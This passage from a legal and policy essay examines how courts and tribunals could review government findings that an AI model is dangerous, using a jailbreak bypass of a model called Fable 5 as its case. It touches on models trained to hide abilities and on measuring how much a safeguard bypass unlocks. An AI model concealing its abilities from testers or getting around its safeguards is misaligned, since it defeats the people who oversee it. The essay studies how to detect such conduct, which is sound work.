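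Publication is harder because a full set of prompts for a serious attack may be too dangerous to release, though UK AISI and CAISI have published accounts of some of their tests. The Supreme Court did not make publication compulsory, so a judge could reasonably accept a private review by a second laboratory instead. A company's own report would deserve less trust if it had no outside review and no record of failed attempts.

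The error rate is the biggest problem. Testers can calculate the statistical uncertainty in a score, but they seldom know how often their methods miss an ability that a model has. The hidden-ability exercise that would test a referee laboratory's skill could also measure how often the laboratory misses an ability. If it found the ability in 18 of 20 models trained to hide it, its measured miss rate would be 10%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 32%.

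That range matters when the laboratory finds nothing in a new model. Suppose experts had thought there was a 30% chance that the model had the ability, and the laboratory never reports an ability that isn't there. With a 10% miss rate, the chance that the model has the ability after all is

(0.3 × 0.10) / (0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7) ≈ 4%.

With a 32% miss rate, it is about 12%. A jury told only that the laboratory had found nothing couldn't tell these cases apart, and real models might hide their abilities better than the practice models did.

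On standards, individual laboratories have protocols, but elicitation still depends heavily on the tester's skill. Under Kumho Tire, a judge can assess that skill by asking whether the expert was as careful for the lawsuit as a good tester would be at work. If UK AISI would normally use 50 million tokens on a task, an expert who stopped at two million and declared the model harmless would need to explain why that was enough.

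General acceptance would be a problem too. Specialists broadly accept testing models on simulated attacks, but they don't agree on what score shows that a model is dangerous. This disagreement matters more in state courts. Of the three states with frontier AI laws, New York and Illinois still use the general acceptance test, and California uses a version of it for new scientific techniques.

Even a reliable test result may not support the expert's conclusion. If a model successfully attacks a simulated network without active defenders, the expert must explain why that predicts success against a real hospital. The mouse studies in Joiner raised a somewhat similar problem. The developer's expert could face the same difficulty. Anthropic would, for example, if it cited its comparison with weaker models to show that the Fable 5 bypass could produce nothing worse.

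A federal judge would probably admit well-documented evidence that a model succeeded at a task, but limit what the expert could say about real networks. Testimony that a model lacks an ability should face more resistance, at least until laboratories can measure how often they fail to detect an ability that a model has.

### Whether Daubert made judges stricter

Federal judges seem to have become stricter about expert evidence in the 1990s. In Federal Judicial Center surveys, 75% of judges in 1991 said they had admitted all the expert testimony offered in their most recent civil trial, compared with 59% in 1998. Dixon and Gill (2001) studied 399 federal court opinions for RAND and found that judges rejected a growing share of challenged evidence after Daubert. That share later fell, perhaps because lawyers had learned which experts not to offer.

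It is less clear that the wording of the test was responsible. Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, reasoned that defendants who thought Daubert was tougher on plaintiffs would try harder to move cases from state courts that still used Frye to federal court. They found no evidence that a state's choice of test made a difference. This method is limited because it measures what lawyers did, and they may have had other reasons for choosing a court. But the result fits the idea that Daubert made judges more alert to weak science, whichever test they formally used.

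Judges may also apply the factors without fully understanding them. Gatowski and colleagues (2001) surveyed 400 state judges and found that only about one in twenty clearly understood falsifiability, and a similarly small share understood error rates. A judge who struggled with these ideas would struggle even more with a dispute over token budgets.

### Experts who testify together

Australian courts and tribunals developed a procedure that makes experts answer one another. It is formally called concurrent evidence and informally "hot-tubbing". It usually works like this:

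1. Each side's experts write their own reports.
2. The experts meet without the lawyers and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why.
3. They take the oath and sit together in court.
4. The judge goes through the disputed points one at a time. The experts explain their views, respond to each other and ask each other questions.
5. The lawyers question them too.

This resembles the exchange of letters that Mazur organised between scientists who disagreed about power lines, except that a judge can order the experts to take part. It also differs from appointing a neutral expert because each side keeps its own witnesses.

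Evaluations of the procedure are favourable but weak. In a 2005 study by Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal of its own use of the procedure, members mostly thought it gave them better evidence and made the experts' opinions easier to compare. Most of the judges, lawyers and experts in a Manchester pilot also liked it, though the pilot covered few cases. None of this research randomly assigned cases to the new format, and no one could check whether judges reached the right answer more often. England and Wales added the procedure to their court rules in 2013. The legal scholar Gary Edmond has argued that enthusiasm for the procedure far exceeds the evidence for it. A confident expert may dominate a careful one, and experts may agree in private because it is easier than arguing.

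For AI disputes, the joint statement seems more valuable than the hearing. Before writing it, the government's tester and the developer's could compare logs, and might discover that they had used different budgets. If they still disagreed, they could name an experiment that would settle the dispute. But a government expert who had seen classified evidence might be unable to explain it to the developer's expert, and the statement would then leave out the most important point.

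### Two judges and leaded petrol

None of these rules would have stopped the Commerce Department from relying on Amazon's paper in June. Rule 702 controls what experts may say in court, but officials can act on evidence no judge has screened. If someone sues, the judge normally reviews the material officials had when they decided.

Judges have long disagreed about how to review official findings that rest on scientific evidence. In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in petrol, under a law that let it control fuel additives that "will endanger" public health. The evidence was suggestive, but no single study proved that lead from car exhausts was making people ill. The full federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the order by 5–4 in Ethyl Corp. v. EPA (1976). The majority held that an agency with a duty to prevent harm does not have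 to wait for proof of cause and effect.

Two judges in the majority, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed about what judges should review. Bazelon thought that judges who knew little science were "dangerously unreliable" reviewers of technical evidence. He wanted them to check the agency's procedure instead, making sure it had disclosed its evidence, heard criticism and explained itself, so that scientists and the public could judge the result. Leventhal replied that Congress had told courts to review the substance of such decisions, and that judges had to learn enough science to do so, though they should still show restraint.

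Either approach would have exposed weaknesses in the Fable 5 order. Bazelon would have asked why Anthropic had no proper chance to answer the government's evidence. Leventhal would have read Amazon's paper and looked for the argument connecting a few known flaws to the full power of Mythos. A judge has to do more under Leventhal's method, but can catch a bad argument even when the procedure was perfect.

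The Supreme Court largely ended Bazelon's approach in 1978 by ruling in Vermont Yankee that courts generally can't make agencies follow more procedures than the law requires. Congress would have to require the extra procedures by statute, as the July version of the FRONTIER Act tries to do.

### Deference at the frontier of science

In a dispute about AI, government lawyers would most like to cite Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that nuclear waste in permanent storage would release nothing harmful into the environment, though nobody could be certain of that. The Supreme Court upheld the assumption because the commission was making predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science". The Court said that judges reviewing this kind of judgement must generally be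 "at [their] most deferential".

The Court deferred partly because the commission had openly discussed the uncertainty, used the assumption for a limited purpose, and deliberately overstated the environmental harm in other figures in the same table. The Court also distinguished scientific predictions from simple findings of fact. A court should therefore examine an official claim that a jailbreak can be reproduced, which is a fairly simple fact, more closely than a prediction of the damage attackers would do with it next year.

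The reference to special expertise also gives a developer a point to contest. In June, Commerce's AI specialists worked at CAISI. If senior officials acted without consulting them, or against their advice, a judge would have less reason to assume that the decision relied on expertise.

In Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means, but they still review an agency's factual findings deferentially, so the ruling matters less for scientific disputes than for legal ones. In a dispute like June's, judges would decide for themselves whether using a model over the internet counts as an "export", because that is a question of law. Whether a bypass makes the model more dangerous is mainly a question of fact, so Loper Bright doesn't help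 the developer with it.

### Why an export order is hard to challenge

Most challenges to federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets a court set aside a decision that is arbitrary or breaks the law. The June order was issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most Commerce Department actions under it from the APA's rules on procedure and judicial review. Anthropic therefore couldn't have brought an ordinary claim that the order was arbitrary, even if the evidence for it was poor.

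A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its legal powers. The second argument seldom works. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington rejected such a claim by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company that Commerce had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The Supreme Court compared these claims in 2025 to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw late in an American football game. The challenger must show that the agency did something the statute clearly forbids, so the government may win even if its reading of the law is debatable.

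The exemption has a sensible purpose, because export controls often depend on intelligence and diplomacy, and a long lawsuit could let a sensitive product leave the country before a judge rules. But Congress wrote it mainly for shipments and transfers of technology abroad. The exemption protects officials much more than seems necessary when they use the same statute to take a product away from Americans.

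Constitutional claims are more promising because of Ralls v. CFIUS (2014). Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, had bought four wind-farm companies in Oregon near a site the US Navy used. President Obama ordered it to sell them on national security grounds. The statute barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the appeals court held that Ralls still had a right to due process. The government had to tell the company what it planned to do, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The judges did not decide whether the wind farms were a threat.

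The same court applied this reasoning in August 2026 to Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. The Pentagon had put it on a list of "Chinese military companies", which can't win certain government contracts. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, Garcia (2026) held for a unanimous court that the company should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it before the listing became final. The Pentagon argued that companies with advance notice might hide their ties to foreign governments. Garcia replied that officials need a "particularized" reason to delay a hearing and can't rely on national security in general. The government also argued that a hearing would have made no difference, but the court refused to assume this because Hesai had never had one.

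Four days earlier, the court had partly sided with DJI, the Chinese drone maker. The D.C. Circuit (2026) recounts that the Pentagon listed DJI without notice in 2022, refused to remove it, and listed it again without notice in 2024. *Litigator of the Week* (2026) reports that the appeals court faulted the trial judge for upholding the listing on reasoning the Pentagon had not given. If that rule applied to the Fable 5 order, a judge couldn't have upheld it with a better argument about jailbreaks than the officials had made. But DJI won that point under the APA, so the rule might not help against an export order.

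Neither company got off the list by winning. The Pentagon can give Hesai its hearing and then list it again on the same evidence.

Anthropic could have used Ralls to demand Amazon's paper and any other unclassified evidence from the government. Officials could reasonably have replied that they had to act quickly, since a working jailbreak in a product with a vast number of users is a more specific reason for haste than the Pentagon offered in Hesai. They could also have argued that the order took away nothing the Constitution protects, because courts have long held that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. That second argument is weaker for an order that also covered foreigners inside the United States and, in practice, shut off every American customer. Even if urgency justified acting first, it is hard to see why it would have justified withholding unclassified evidence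 for the next eighteen days.

### Whether the law allowed the June order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for a certain export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

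According to Mayer Brown, the letter cited two legal powers. One lets the department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. The rule also applied to Canadians, so the second power is an odd basis for it.

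Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic probably doesn't export anything when a foreigner types a question into Fable 5. Export rules cover the "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person, and a user sees only the model's answers, not its parameters or code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Mayer Brown says the department's three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, are widely relied upon for the view that remote access to software is not an export. In January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power.

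The government can answer that access to a model gives away part of the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask the model an enormous number of questions and train a copy on the replies, a process called distillation. The essay responds that the rules already exclude a similar case. Giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program doesn't count as a release, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

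Rozenshtein suggests that the government would do better to argue that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to develop tools for cyberattacks. That could justify controlling the dangerous answers. To justify blocking every answer, including recipes and homework help, the department would have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably stop the dangerous ones. The legal question would then depend on how well the safeguards worked, which was disputed, and a judge might have had to hear evidence on what the bypass could do.

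Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. No judge has therefore ruled on the legal theory behind the order, and the department could use it again.

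The critics seem to have the better reading of the export rules, but they might still have lost in court, because judges require a clear violation. Legislation would be a firmer basis for such orders. Nine months before the dispute, Mark and Scher (2025) argued in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass a new law before an agency could require approval for AI models. They expected courts to accept a well-designed approval system, even if the First Amendment protects some AI software as speech. They also warned that ordinary rule-making might be too slow for AI.

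### Two rulings on Anthropic and the Pentagon

Courts ruled in 2026 on another dispute between Anthropic and the government, and reached opposite results. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The department issued two designations under different statutes, so the company had to sue in two courts, as Anthropic (2026) explains in its brief.

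Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (August 27, 2026). The statute in the case defines the risk as one of sabotage or subversion by an adversary. She found that it covers covert acts, not an open argument about contract terms.

The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum. An official who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic produced it one business day after Hegseth announced the result, although the department's rules gave the job to its intelligence chief. The day after the designation became final, the same official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

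The government's lawyers asked the court for its "most deferential" review of their predictions, a phrase from Baltimore Gas. Judge Lin said the designation failed even under maximum deference, because nobody had given a reason to think that Anthropic would sabotage its models. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a hearing.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on September 25 by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). He considered it Hegseth's responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology, and noted that the department had excluded Claude after Anthropic refused to relax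 its contractual limits on how customers could use it. Judge Karen Henderson dissented over whether the company met the statute's definition.

The different statutes explain part of the split, but the judges also seem to have disagreed about how much to trust the government. Judge Lin compared the government's stated fears with what officials had done and found those fears hard to believe. The appeals court had been more cautious in April, when it refused to suspend the designation after weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against judicial interference with military technology during an active conflict.

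Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government appealed in April against Judge Lin's earlier temporary injunction.

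Neither case concerned a capability test. In California, the closest thing to a technical dispute was whether Anthropic could tamper with Claude after the Pentagon had installed it. The government stopped relying on that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Judge Lin didn't need to choose between experts. Officials who believed they had proof of a dangerous jailbreak would probably not make a similar concession.

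Some of the arguments that won in California would also be much weaker against an export order:

| Anthropic's argument | Result in California | Against an export order |
|---|---|---|
| The government punished it for its speech | Won | Available |
| It had no notice or chance to respond beforehand | Won | Available, but the government could plead urgency and deny any right to export |
| It didn't meet the statute's definition | Won | Works only if the violation is very clear |
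| The decision was arbitrary and its reasons were a pretext | Won | Not available under the APA, though evidence of pretext would support the speech claim |

Only the last argument would lead a judge to compare a finding with the test results behind it. A developer with strong evidence that its model was harmless would therefore have to spend most of an export case on other arguments.

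## Secret evidence, access to the model and what happens while the dispute is open

Whoever reviews a dangerous-capability finding may have to rely on evidence that one side isn't allowed to see. The government may hold classified intelligence, such as an intercepted message showing that a foreign group already uses a jailbreak, and disclosing it could expose the source. The developer holds its methods for building and protecting the model, as well as the weights, the trained model's parameters. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. Either side may also hold details that would help an attacker, such as working jailbreak prompts or an exploit for an unpatched flaw.

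Attack details are usually the easiest secret evidence to handle, because both parties can see them and only the public has to be kept from seeing them. Classified intelligence is the hardest, because a company may lose its case on evidence it never had a chance to rebut.

### Security-cleared advocates

British judges used to protect secrets in civil cases mainly by excluding them. If disclosing material would harm national security, neither side could use it. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022), by the judge Sir Duncan Ouseley, this could force the government to settle claims it might have won, or deprive a claimant of the evidence that proved its case.

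Since 2013 the higher civil courts have been able to hear such evidence in a closed material procedure:

1. The government, or another party, asks the court to allow closed evidence.
2. The excluded party nominates a special advocate, a security-cleared lawyer, whom the government's law officers then appoint.
3. The advocate reads the secret material. From then on, the advocate generally can't consult the excluded party, though the party can still send information.
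4. The advocate argues for disclosing more of the material, often as a summary, and challenges the rest in a closed hearing.
5. The judge considers all the evidence and usually writes one public judgment and one secret one.

The judge, the government's team and the special advocate see all the evidence. The excluded company sees only the open evidence and the summaries, but it can contest both, call its own experts and ask for fuller summaries. If its right to a fair trial requires disclosure, the government must disclose the material or concede the point, and sometimes the whole case.

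Ouseley concluded that almost none of the cases he reviewed could have gone ahead without the closed material procedure. The procedure can also help the government's opponents. Campaigners against arms exports to Saudi Arabia won in the Court of Appeal because closed material rebutted the presumption that officials had acted properly.

In an AI dispute, the main weakness is that the advocate can't go back to the developer with questions. Suppose a secret test log shows a model breaking into a server. The developer's engineers might see at once that the testers had left the server open, while a lawyer could easily miss it. The advocate would need a security-cleared technical expert, and the government should have to disclose the test set-up even when it withholds the intelligence that prompted the test.

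The British case most like a developer's challenge to a security order involved LetterOne, an investment group based in Luxembourg. In December 2022 ministers ordered it to sell Upp, a small broadband company. *L1T FM Holdings UK Limited v Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (Farbey, 2024) records that LetterOne accepted that its ownership created a security risk but argued that milder measures would have been enough. It lost 23 months after the order. *Stringent UK company and data protection laws are no defence*, by the law firm Travers Smith, says the judge reached her decision on the open evidence and found support for it in the closed material. It also says the government first presented its summaries of secret documents so that they looked like complete originals, which would keep a company from knowing to ask what had been left out.

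A worse failure came to light this year. Rachel Toney, a special advocate in a case about alleged British complicity in torture, had kept files from an earlier case and was using them to argue for more disclosure. On January 20, three government employees went to her chambers while she was out. One was on the team representing the government against her side. Her chambers' staff let them into her safe. The employees took the files, including her notes, and deleted a folder from her secure laptop.

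Chamberlain (2026), in *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, found that the visit was not unlawful and that the intelligence officers had no improper purpose. The files had gone into tamper-proof bags, and no government lawyer in the case had read them. But he identified five failings, including a baseless suggestion that Toney had behaved improperly and security staff's belief that her notes belonged to them. The government returned everything in February, and its most senior lawyer called the episode "a collective failure". An AI tribunal should therefore not let either party keep the other side's notes.

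Special advocates have also complained for years about poor support. Thirty-three of them made a joint submission to Ouseley, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2021), and he agreed that they needed more resources. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) counts only 13 applications in the year to June 2025, so even a modest budget should help considerably.

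Special advocates could fill a gap in American proposals. Ralls gives a company a right to only the unclassified evidence, while the July FRONTIER text would make the Commerce Secretary show the developer everything he relied on. If a cleared advocate could see an intelligence report on the developer's behalf, the Secretary could use it without giving it to the developer.

### Locked rooms for aircraft prices

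The United States and the European Union spent years at the WTO accusing each other of subsidising their aircraft makers, Boeing and Airbus. To prove harm, they needed sales prices and production costs that each manufacturer wanted to keep from the other. An annex to the WTO's *United States – Conditional Tax Incentives for Large Civil Aircraft* sets out the confidentiality rules for one of these cases, including stricter ones for the most sensitive data.

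Each side could name up to 30 officials and 20 outside advisers to see that data. The advisers could include aircraft manufacturers' outside lawyers but not their employees. Those named read the data in locked rooms, on sealed laptops or computers with no network connection, and could take away only handwritten notes and aggregated figures. Other governments following the case could not see the data.

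The excluded manufacturer could therefore contest its rival's figures only through its government and outside lawyers. Either side could object to the other's advisers, demand a redacted version clear enough to understand, or challenge a secrecy label. The panel could publish conclusions based on secret data but not the data itself. The WTO report in a related case, *United States – Measures Affecting Trade in Large Civil Aircraft*, has brackets in place of the confidential passages.

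These arrangements can handle a lot of material. In the Airbus case, the parties exchanged hundreds of questions and answers under similar protections in about five months, according to antidumping.vn's *Dispute Settlement DS316*.

The rule on disputed confidentiality labels would work badly for AI disputes. If the panel decided that information didn't deserve its label, the party that submitted it could withdraw it, and the panel had to return or destroy it. A developer could use the same right to withdraw an awkward test log, much as the United States and Canada withheld their studies of one hormone in the beef case. An adjudicator in an AI dispute should be able to keep relevant evidence under protection, or assume that any evidence a party withdraws would have hurt its case.

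A reading room also isn't enough for testing a model. An economist can check a price list there by hand, but a tester has to run the model, often thousands of times.

### A committee for hazardous details

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that a committee decide when researchers may withhold dangerous material. It would include the lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and at least one outside expert. Research used to justify releasing a model would need a standing body that keeps minutes.

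To approve a restriction, the members would have to state in writing who could misuse the material, how they could do so, how likely and serious the harm is, and whether redaction or controlled access would reduce it. They would also choose one of four levels of release, from fully public to delayed, and set a date or condition for reconsidering the decision. A public log would list the kinds of material withheld and the names of the members who signed.

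The committee and any vetted testers would see the material. Everyone else could still argue that the restriction was too broad, that the committee wasn't independent, or that the review date had passed. A second committee would hear any challenge, and at least half of its members would have taken no part in the first decision.

The public log is the best part of the plan, because outsiders can't challenge a restriction they have never heard of. The membership rules are weaker, because the researcher who wants to withhold the material would help decide whether it can be withheld, and up to half the members of an appeal committee could be reviewing their own decision. In a dispute between a developer and a government, it would be fairer for each side to name one expert and for someone neutral to chair. Navaie lists a trial with a journal, funder or laboratory as a future step, so nobody knows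 how quickly such a committee would work.

All these procedures protect particular pieces of evidence. They are no reason to hide the rules of the process, as the US government does with its testing framework.

### What a neutral tester needs

A neutral tester needs a fixed version of the product, the ability to switch its safeguards on and off, full logs of the disputed runs, including failed attempts, and enough computing power to decide for itself how much to use in its tests. It could then measure how much of a model's ability a bypass like Amazon's unlocks.

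Suppose, as an invented example, that a model completes 5% of a set of attacks with its safeguards on, 60% with them off, and 15% with them on when the tester uses the bypass. The bypass then unlocks

(15 − 5) / (60 − 5) ≈ 18%

of what the safeguards were holding back. Officials who thought the bypass released the full power of Mythos would have expected a figure near 100%, while Anthropic's account implied one near zero. If a weaker public model also completes the same 15%, the bypass adds nothing to what attackers already have, at least on these tasks. The tester should report results task by task, because a bypass that opened only the few most dangerous attacks would also get a low overall figure.

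The tester can do nearly all of this without taking the weights away:

| What the tester wants to check | How to check it on the developer's premises |
|---|---|
| The files are the disputed version | Compare their hash with one recorded at release |
| The answers really come from those files | Watch staff load them onto an isolated machine, then replay some old runs |
| Nobody has edited the logs | Use logs in which each entry includes a hash of the one before, so that a change breaks the chain |
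| The safeguards fail as claimed | Run the recorded prompts with safeguards on and off |
| The model isn't hiding an ability | Retrain a copy, or examine its internal workings, on the same machine |

Even if the hash matches, a dishonest developer could send the tester's questions to a different model. Replaying old runs makes this harder, because the model should produce nearly the same text when given the same prompt, settings and random seed, although small differences between chips can alter it. The last check requires the most trust, since the tester must be free to modify a copy of the model, not just send it prompts.

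If a government doesn't want the company to see its test prompts, the tester could encrypt the log and give the key to the adjudicator, who would open it only if someone challenged the result.

Such checks would be new to most of the field. Navaie looked at ten papers on AI safety and alignment and found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external attack on its main claim. The sample is small and only one person assessed it, but it suggests that neutral testers would have few established practices to build on.

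### When to restrict first

Even a fast test takes days, and someone has to decide whether the public can use the model in the meantime. WTO rules allow provisional measures on incomplete evidence but don't supply a formula for when they are worth their cost. A simple one is to restrict the model while the dispute is open if

p × h > c,

where p is the probability that the finding is right, h is the expected daily harm that the restriction would prevent if it is right, and c is the daily cost of the restriction.

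In a hypothetical case, c is $20 million and h is $500 million. Restriction is worthwhile if p is above 20/500, or 4%. At a probability of 10%, restriction costs $20 million a day and prevents an expected $50 million of harm. At 2%, it prevents only $10 million, which is less than it costs.

An h of $500 million could mean a 1% daily chance of a $50 billion attack. But h includes only harm that the restriction would prevent, so it would be close to zero if attackers could switch to an equally good model. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models was in effect an argument about h.

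The cost c should cover everyone's losses, including those of defenders who can no longer use the model to repair their software. It differs from the developer's lost revenue because when a customer moves to a rival's product, the developer loses the whole sale, but the customer loses only the difference between the two products.

The low threshold in this example supports the officials who wanted to act quickly in June, because a 4% chance is well short of proof. But the estimate still has to come from evidence, and an adjudicator should ask for at least a reproducible result before assigning a value to p.

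### Whose numbers

The formula is easy to manipulate. Suppose each side changes the neutral estimate of h by a factor of ten and that of c by a factor of two:

| Estimate | h per day | c per day | Restriction pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $500 million | $20 million | 4% |
| Government's | $5 billion | $10 million | 0.2% |
| Developer's | $50 million | $40 million | 80% |

On the government's figures, almost any rumour justifies an order. On the developer's, the government would need something close to proof.

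Even honest parties can end up there. Officials will be blamed if an attack follows a warning they ignored, but they don't pay for a needless shutdown. The developer bears much of the cost of a shutdown, and strangers would suffer most of the harm from an attack. Compensation would make officials take c more seriously, but companies can't count on it. LetterOne's appeal over the lack of compensation failed in 2025, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal clarifies compensation rights*. Full compensation, however, might make a government hesitate in a real emergency because it is worried about the bill.

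An adjudicator could agree on rough values of h for different kinds of attack before any dispute, and then compare each side's figures with its conduct. If a government puts h at $5 billion, it should be able to explain why it has left a similar model on the market, and a developer that claims to be losing $40 million a day should be able to trace that figure to its accounts.

### Making a wrong order cheaper

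Better estimates won't prevent every mistake, so orders should expire soon enough to limit the damage. At $20 million a day, a mistaken order that lasts eighteen days, as the one against Fable 5 did, costs $360 million. One that expires after five days costs $100 million, and one that runs for the 45 days in the July FRONTIER text would cost $900 million. British ministers can make interim orders during a review of 30 working days, which they can extend by another 45. That may suit the sale of a broadband company, but a mistaken order lasting the full 15 weeks would cost $2.1 billion. Officials should have to produce new evidence to renew an order, or they will soon renew orders routinely.

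A narrower restriction can be better than a full shutdown even when the full shutdown passes the test. Suppose that blocking only cybersecurity requests would prevent 80% of the harm at a tenth of the cost. This would cost $2 million a day and prevent $400 million a day in harm if the finding is right, so it is worthwhile if the probability that the finding is right is above 0.5%. A full shutdown would prevent another $100 million in harm for another $18 million, which is worthwhile only if that probability is above 18%. Between 0.5% and 18%, the narrow order is the best choice.

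The Commerce Department took two weeks to reach a narrower restriction on Mythos 5 in June. British officials compare such options before they issue a final order. In LetterOne's case, the minister had a written assessment of milder measures, including limits on the owner's access to Upp's sensitive sites and data, and audits by a government-approved firm. He chose the forced sale, and the court upheld it, but LetterOne had a specific alternative to argue about.

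Disclosure within days does most to shorten a wrong order, because it lets someone test the finding. Suppose p starts at 10%, and a three-day retest confirms a correct finding 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. The retest will fail to confirm the finding in 82% of cases. The probability that the finding is right then drops to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.2%,

which is below the 4% threshold, so the order should end. If the retest does confirm the finding, p rises to 50% and the order should stay.

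The test would be cheap. Trying 30 software flaws 20 times each in three set-ups takes 1,800 runs. At UK AISI's figure of about $10 a run, that comes to about $18,000, less than the restriction costs in a minute and a half. Even if a newer model cost a hundred times as much to run, the test would cost only about as much as two hours of the restriction.

A three-day deadline won't help if the parties spend the first month arguing about secrecy. In LetterOne's case, the court took eleven weeks just to approve the use of closed evidence. An AI tribunal would need cleared advocates, testers and a secure room before its first dispute. The government would then have, say, three days to give its evidence to the developer, or to the developer's special advocate if the evidence was classified. The developer should have the same deadline for providing its logs and the frozen model. For each day the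 developer was late, the order should expire a day later, to stop it escaping a restriction by keeping the testers out.
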